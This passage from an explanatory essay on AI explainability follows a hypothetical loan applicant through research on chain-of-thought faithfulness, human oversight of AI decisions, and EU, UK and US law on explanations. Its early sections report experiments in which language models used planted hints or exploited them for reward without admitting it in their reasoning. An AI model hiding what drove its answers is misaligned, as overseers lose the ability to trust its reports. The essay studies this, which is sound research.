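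### Why a language model's reasoning may not be its reason

A separate program produces SHAP values and counterfactuals, but a language model can write its own explanation. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, though readers can easily assume that it does.

But a language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece can depend on everything before it, including the original prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to an answer. In the first, the prompt shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the answer. In the second, something in the prompt affects the answer directly, and the reasoning could look the same if that part of the prompt were missing. A model that assessed Alex's application by the second route could write three paragraphs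 about late payments but refuse the loan because of the postcode.

Training may do little to prevent this. If developers reward a model only for correct answers, nothing directly encourages it to describe accurately how it found them.

Researchers can test whether a system's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes 2023 experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also reports tests with inserted errors, and links how much the reasoning influences the answer to how difficult the task is.

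### The hint experiments

In the best-known tests, researchers plant a hint in the prompt so that they know one thing that influenced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the correct option was in the same position in every worked example. In others, an apparent authority suggested an answer. These hints shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

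Researchers at Anthropic extended the method in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from a supposed expert, an earlier answer attributed to the model, and an answer key that someone had obtained improperly. The researchers counted the cases in which a hint changed the answer and calculated

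acknowledgment rate = (cases where the reasoning admits the hint's influence) / (cases where the hint changed the answer)

When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that concealed a hint tended to be longer than those that admitted one, so readers could not have spotted the problem by looking for short reasoning. In a further experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

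Those models are now old. Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) released up to early 2026. The study covered 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged the influence of an earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases.

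These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A gap of five points between two models may therefore be meaningless, but a gap between 40% and 90% almost certainly isn't.

Most people read a model's answer and not the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it:

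| Hint appears in the reasoning | Hint appears in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that was visible in the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgment rate in the other study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. The word search is crude, since it would miss a paraphrase and could count words such as "source" or "pattern" that had nothing to do with the hint. But it looked for the same words in both texts and found a very large difference between them.

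*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers newer commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and several GPT and Gemini models. These models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones. The companies show only a summary of the models' reasoning, which may omit some acknowledgments, so the rates are not comparable with those for models that show the full text.

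The difference between correct and incorrect hints also appeared in an earlier experiment that Young cites. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a model is more likely to discuss a hint that conflicts with its own working. If so, tests with incorrect hints may make models look more open than they are about influences that seem reasonable. But incorrect hints make it easier to detect whether a hint changed the answer. *CRoS* (2026) uses them only on questions that the model gets right without a hint, so that a switch to the wrong answer is good evidence that the hint caused it. With a correct hint, the model might have found the answer anyway.

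### Is imperfect reasoning still informative?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. No short text can include everything that affected an answer. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, the rate of hint mentions rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

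They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. A model that sees a suggested answer might give more weight to the evidence for it, which might then determine the model's answer. Each step would have helped produce the answer, but the reader would not know why the model chose those steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) similarly suggests that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences.

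This is a fair objection to calling all such reasoning false, but it would not help Alex much. Suppose Alex's postcode led the model to give weight to late payments that it would have disregarded for another applicant. The late payments would be a cause of the refusal, but the explanation would still leave out the discrimination.

Better evidence for the usefulness of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their test, a model answers a question about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

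NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If an explanation raised the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it would remove a third of the errors, so the NSG would be 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped observers, with gains between 11% and 37%. The results were similar when observers read the chain of reasoning instead of the explanation written for users. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own criteria and are not just producing reasons that anyone might find sensible.

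Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer into making the wrong prediction, and the rate was about 7% for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Such failures did not usually involve protected characteristics. In the income-prediction task, changing someone's education made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex or race made little difference.

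The observers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would benefit as much. The questions also had only two possible answers and came mostly from simple tables of data. Even so, the experiment counters the claim that models' explanations are empty. It is also compatible with the theorems of Günther and colleagues, which concern what a recipient can know for certain from techniques such as SHAP. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help on average. An average gain is useful to an engineer who reads thousands of explanations, but Alex can't tell whether the explanation for one refusal is among the misleading 7%.

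The bank could test Alex's case directly by rerunning the model with a different postcode. It would need to run the model many times with each postcode, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out in its criticism of existing tests. If the model refused the loan in 90 of 100 runs with the real postcode and in 30 of 100 with another, the postcode would clearly have mattered, whatever reasons the model gave.

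## Do explanations help people oversee a system?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to the bank's credit officer unless it makes the officer better at confirming correct refusals and overturning wrong ones.

An overseer can fail by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one, which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call over-reliance and under-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also counts handing over a decision the system should not make, and notes that some people may rely on a system to avoid responsibility.

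### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose the officer reviews 100 applications and the system is right about 80 of them. Each application has only two possible outcomes, so rejecting a wrong output always gives the right decision. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs the officer accepts (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
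| Wrong outputs the officer accepts (out of 20) | 8 | 15 |
| Times the officer agrees with the system | 80 | 91 |
| Correct final decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 76 + 5 = 81 |

With the explanation, the officer agrees with the system more often and makes three more mistakes. The bank might not notice, because 81 is still better than the 80 that the system would get right by itself. In general,

final accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

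where a is the system's accuracy, c is the share of correct outputs that the officer accepts, and r is the share of wrong outputs that the officer accepts.

If the system were right 95% of the time and the officer behaved in the same way, the explanation would raise final accuracy from 88.5% to 91.5%. The officer would be no better at spotting mistakes, but would agree more often with a system that is usually right. Accuracy would be higher still, at 95%, if the bank used the system without the officer.

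### Explanations and accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in several earlier experiments reporting that explanations made people more accurate, the AI alone did better than the person and AI together. In one experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87%.

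Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others saw these and an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the test questions.

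On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. Adding an explanation gave 88%, not a significant difference, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's top answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could easily spot those mistakes.

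This result counts against the first view as an approach to oversight. LIME produced many of the highlights, and they helped no more than a single confidence figure did. Highlights chosen by a person did no better, so a better technique for choosing them might not solve the problem.

Newer experiments with language models show a similar pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw an explanation without sources answered correctly more often when the model was right (78.2% of the time) and less often when it was wrong (17.2%) than people who saw no explanation. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it explained its predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where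 the prediction was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed.

These results also limit what a bank can learn from the tests by Mayne and colleagues. Explanations in those tests helped observers predict what a model would do, but an officer has to notice when the model is wrong. The results matter for the second view too, because a clear and relevant answer may discourage the further questions that would have exposed a mistake.

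### Explanations with no content

An explanation may persuade people even if it tells them nothing. In an experiment at a library photocopier, Langer and colleagues asked people to let a researcher go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well, at 93%.

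*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other two groups did. People reported similar trust after empty and real explanations.

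With only ten people in each group, this result is only suggestive. The real explanations also stated how certain the system was, and the four people in that group who chose the salad gave this as their reason. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, got a different result when people judged whether Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, and people tended to keep their own intuitive choices. Perhaps empty explanations are less persuasive to people who already have an opinion.

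Eiband and colleagues' result fits the fifth view, especially Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' warning that explanations can strengthen a decision-maker's authority without improving the decision. The result also suggests that experiments comparing a real explanation with no explanation should include an empty explanation too. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether the real explanation's content made any difference.

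### A readable model and an odd apartment

Supporters of the fourth view might expect a readable model to do better, because the overseer can see the whole calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the main design, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its output. The models gave the same estimate for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

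People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its estimates for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, people would have been more accurate if they had simply accepted those estimates.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

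The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw the formula did no worse than the rest. In the fourth, some people saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

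These results are evidence against relying on lay overseers to catch a model's errors just because they can read it. Readability can still be useful, though. The researchers could choose a revealing test case because they had read the formula and seen that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Engineers at a bank could look for weaknesses in a scorecard in the same way, then have the system warn the officer about unusual files.

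### Making people think first

The third apartment experiment suggests that it matters when an overseer sees the output. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised and explained how each replacement would affect the carbohydrate content and flavour.

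Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing, because they interrupt quick judgements. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
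| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. People could have found the omission by comparing its list with the picture, but only 8% of their answers were correct when they saw the explanation immediately. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%, still far below people's accuracy on the same questions without the AI.

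Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the questions. People also found these designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A bank that asked its officers which design they preferred might therefore choose the less safe one. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy mentally demanding work.

Everyone who had the AI's help could see an explanation, so the experiment does not show what the explanations contributed. It supports the part of the fifth view that concerns the whole decision process. A bank could require the officer to record a provisional decision before opening the score, whatever kind of explanation came with it.

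Explanations can also vary from case to case. When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues also showed people the argument for its second most likely answer. People agreed with the unsure AI less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing a supporting explanation only when the user's trust is low, since that is when people are most likely to dismiss good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the best kind of support depends on the task, so a design that worked in a hospital may not work in a bank.

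### When an explanation is cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the best account of why explanations so often fail. Checking an explanation takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they gain by being right. If checking takes about as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the output without checking it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

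They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares and slow to solve by hand, it reduced over-reliance. In a follow-up analysis, it also increased accuracy on these mazes.

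The form of the explanation mattered as well. These results are for the largest mazes:

| What people saw besides the suggested exit | Over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | High |
| The route in words ("left, left, up…") | About the same as with nothing |
| The route highlighted on the maze | Lower |
| A highlighted route that stopped at the wall it crossed | Lower than with words or nothing |
| A highlighted route that turned blue after crossing a wall | None, among 15 people |

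People also over-relied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

Other research on the form of explanations has more mixed results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text, and a wrong picture combined with wrong text could be doubly misleading. When the picture and the text conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI. Highlighting worked in the mazes because it made the mistake visible, not because it is safer in itself.

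A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. An attribution can't prove that a refusal is right, since it would be the same if the late payments listed for Alex were someone else's. To give the credit officer something like the highlighted route, the bank could link each payment to the lender's original record and mark any difference between the name or address on that record and Alex's. The provenance records that supporters of the third view recommend could supply those links. The maze result also favours the second view, since the officer needs to know whether the refusal is right, not which factor weighed most.

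### What 106 experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

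| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured results would have done better, on average, to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide a task.

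Some researchers think that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI.

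The results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to detect whether explanations help only in particular circumstances. Their finding is therefore compatible with the maze studies. The experiments also predate most research on current language models. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more overseers will probably be in the situation where human involvement reduced accuracy in these experiments.

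The bank may still have reason to keep the officer, because the measured results rarely cover everything that matters and the officer may have information that the model lacks, such as a letter from Alex about a disputed payment. The results suggest giving the officer the checks that a person does better, instead of asking for a second opinion on the whole score. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive (+0.22) but too uncertain to rely on.

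### Professional overseers

Many of these experiments used crowd workers, who may take less care than people whose job is to review loans. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a generic AI that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI's recommendations.

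EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission research group, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. The group had earlier reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024). So the problem was that they did not distinguish good advice from bad, not simply that they trusted the AI too much.

That is understandable, because an overseer, like an applicant, sees one file at a time. The result strongly supports the fifth view's requirement that organisations test a system before they use it, since the professionals did not filter out the system's bias afterwards.

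### What an overseer needs besides an explanation

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The last two columns apply these conditions to the credit officer.

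| Condition | Meaning | What the officer needs | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Authority to overturn a refusal or offer a smaller loan | The bank sends the refusal before the review |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when | Knowledge that records can be matched to the wrong person, and a way to check | Too little time, or seeing the score first |
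| Self-control | The overseer can choose any available action and carry it out | Enough rest and variety to keep concentrating | Exhaustion or monotony |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to do what the role requires | A wish to find wrong refusals | A bonus for closing cases quickly |

Sterz and colleagues place explanations under epistemic access, together with training, expertise and inputs that people can understand. An explanation can therefore help with only part of one of the four conditions. The officer also needs to know what the system leaves out and which remedies are available.

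The conditions help explain the experimental results. Cognitive forcing improves epistemic access by giving people time to form their own view. The larger bonus in the maze study gave people a stronger intention to find the right answer. The conditions can also conflict. Making officers account for their decisions may keep them attentive, but if they have to write a report only when they overturn the system, some will confirm refusals they doubt.

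Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. If a bank gave its officers detailed explanations but no power to change a decision, it could not fairly blame them for a wrong refusal.

The framework is based on argument, not experiment, and words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" leave much to judgement. Sterz and colleagues kept these terms vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a loan system need different kinds of oversight. A bank could make the conditions more precise by testing its own officers. It could add files with known errors, including a payment that belongs to someone else, to their normal work and compare how many errors the officers catch with each kind of explanation and with none.

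## Can people use an explanation to challenge a decision?

If the credit officer confirms a wrong refusal, Alex is probably the only other person who will question it. To do that, Alex must learn that a challenge is possible, notice what might be wrong and reach someone who can change the result. The GDPR covers all three, but for years lawyers disagreed about how much it required organisations to explain.

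### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

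Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation that makes such decisions to disclose this and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

None of these provisions uses the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, an introductory paragraph that guides courts but creates no rights by itself. Górski describes scholars as divided between a limited "right to be informed" and a full right to explanation. The wording gives the narrow reading some support. A bank must comply with Article 13 before it decides anything, when it can only describe how its system works in general, and Article 15 repeats the same words. The broad reading relies on the purpose of the rules,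 since Alex can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reasons.

Some national courts took the narrow view. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weight that each factor carried across all its decisions, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled similarly. Alex could learn from such weights that payment history usually matters a great deal, but not whether it mattered this time.

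### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who owes the explanation. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

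This left a gap in the law, because the lender made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA claimed that it made no decision itself. The CJEU (2023) closed the gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

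As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the scores. An agency could argue that the lenders it serves treat the score as one factor among many. If Alex lived in the EU, the agency's duty to explain the score of 715 might therefore depend on how often the bank's officers departed from the score, which Alex has no way of knowing.

### What the court accepts as an explanation

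In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, the opposite of what it had apparently told the operator.

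The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the older dispute by recognising "a genuine right to an explanation". The explanation must cover how the automated process worked and the result it produced for the person affected. It must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data the organisation used and, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. The explanation must be concise, easy to find and easy to understand, and the organisation must give one even if the system is complicated. The judges reasoned that the information is mainly meant to help people contest the decision, which they can't do properly if they don't understand the reasons for it.

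The CJEU rejected a complex formula by itself and a detailed description of every step as explanations because both are too hard to understand. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to list the scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, but its ruling does not stop a company from adding a formula to a readable explanation.

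It also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to explain the extent to which "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But "extent" may require more than one counterfactual, since a single example doesn't show how far the data could vary before the result changed. The limits on one of Günther and colleagues' Explanation Cards would come closer to showing this.

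The table applies the ruling to the kinds of explanation that Alex might receive. Only the first three entries come directly from the judgment.

| Explanation | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| The model's formula or code alone | No |
| A log of every step | No |
| How a change in Alex's data would have changed the result | It could be, if a national court agrees |
| A list of the data used | Probably not alone, because it leaves out how the system used the data |
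| The average weight of each factor across all applicants | Probably not, because it doesn't explain Alex's result |
| A chart of SHAP values | Doubtful, unless plain language explains what the numbers mean |
| A scorecard with Alex's points filled in | Probably, if the items have clear names and the bank explains the threshold |

So the ruling doesn't favour any one technique.

### Trade secrets and false explanations

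Both agencies had cited trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. A country's law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that protects secrets, as Austria's had done.

This procedure prevents the company from deciding alone what it can keep secret. But it could be slow, because someone like Alex may have to complain to a regulator before anyone examines the weights.

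The Viennese court had also asked whether CK was entitled to check that the explanation was true. The CJEU granted this only in part, requiring the agency to explain any difference between its actual assessment and the one it had sent her. But CK had noticed the problem only because her very good score did not fit the refusal. If the agency had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

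People can check their personal data more easily, because Article 15 entitles them to a copy of it and to any available information about where the organisation got data they did not supply. Both rights apply whether or not a machine made the decision. If Alex's file contains someone else's late payments, these rights may be more useful than the right to an explanation.

Courts and regulators are now working out the details. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the content, timing and presentation of explanations, according to *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (Hogan Lovells, 2026).

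### Would Alex's letter pass?

The refusal text that Tsakalakis and colleagues wrote for Alex is a useful test, although it predates the ruling and concerns a British applicant. The text gives a negative credit history as the main reason and lists three late payments by record number.

The text is concise and clear about which data the bank used. It is much weaker on the procedure, because Alex cannot tell that the system compared a score with a threshold or how much the payments lowered the score. The stated reason, that the loan would harm the borrower's finances, justifies the decision but doesn't describe what the system did. The text also doesn't indicate what change in the data would have led to an approval. Before applying, Alex could use sliders to see the effect of a different income, but not of a different payment history.

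The two texts also differ on record 70553, which is a late payment in Alex's text and a missed payment in the bank's internal text. If the model treats late and missed payments differently, Alex's text does not accurately describe what the bank "actually applied".

The letter would therefore probably fail. The bank could repair most of it with a short passage, using the invented scores from the earlier examples:

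"Your credit score was 715, and we approve this loan automatically at 750 or above. Two late payments and one missed payment lowered your score. Without them, it would have been 756 and we would have approved your application."

This reveals no formula and only one threshold. Alex also learns from it that successfully challenging the payment records would change the result. The ruling does not clearly require the bank to mention that it could have offered a smaller loan.

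### New EU rules for credit and AI

A bank can try to avoid Article 22 by having an officer review each refusal. Guidelines from European data protection authorities, which Rijo quotes, require more than "a token review". But an applicant would find it hard to prove that the officer had only clicked a button.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive makes this less important. Since 20 November 2026, its Article 18(8) has applied whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their point of view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision.

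Górski uses the GDPR to interpret the directive because their wording is so similar, which suggests that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling will also influence how the directive is interpreted. But the directive more clearly requires an explanation of how the automated assessment affected the final decision. A bank that relied on both a score and an officer would have to explain what difference the score had made. Górski goes further and reads the directive as requiring a justification.

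Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the Act's high-risk list.

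Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. But "to the extent" could also mean that Article 86 applies where the directive does not, such as to loans secured on a home. For an ordinary consumer loan like Alex's, the letter would probably be similar under either reading.

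It is also somewhat unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. An EU regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Those obligations are in Chapter III of the AI Act, and Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, so a delay to Chapter III alone would not suspend it. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. But Chapter III also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

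Article 22 of the GDPR has lasted better. Rijo reports that the European Commission tried to stop it from being read as a prohibition, but in October 2026 the article still restricted automated decisions in the EU.

### The UK and the United States

The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the articles that replaced Article 22 in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant automated decisions if they give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling but do not have to follow it. The ICO (2026) consulted from March to May on draft guidance about the new rules.

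The new rules apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. In Alex's case, the system refused the application and an officer confirmed the refusal later. The bank would have to show that the officer really considered the file, and that the refusal had not already taken effect.

American law is older and more specific. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from this duty. The duty comes from the Act, so the Bureau could not abolish it by withdrawing its guidance.

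However, the reasons can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it lets lenders name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The commentary also describes two ways for a lender using a scoring system to choose the reasons it gives. It can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or just above the minimum, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below all applicants. The two methods may produce different lists, just as SHAP values can change with the baseline. If most people who barely qualified also had a short credit history, the first method would be less likely to list a short history among Alex's reasons.

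| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | An explanation of the process and result; usually human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment and its effects on the decision; a review |
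| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, where no other EU law provides the right | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; human intervention and a chance to contest |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit | The specific principal reasons |

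The American law gives people the reasons for a decision but, unlike the Consumer Credit Directive, no general right to have the lender reconsider it. An applicant who spots a mistake in a credit report has to dispute it under a separate law.

### What short explanations leave out

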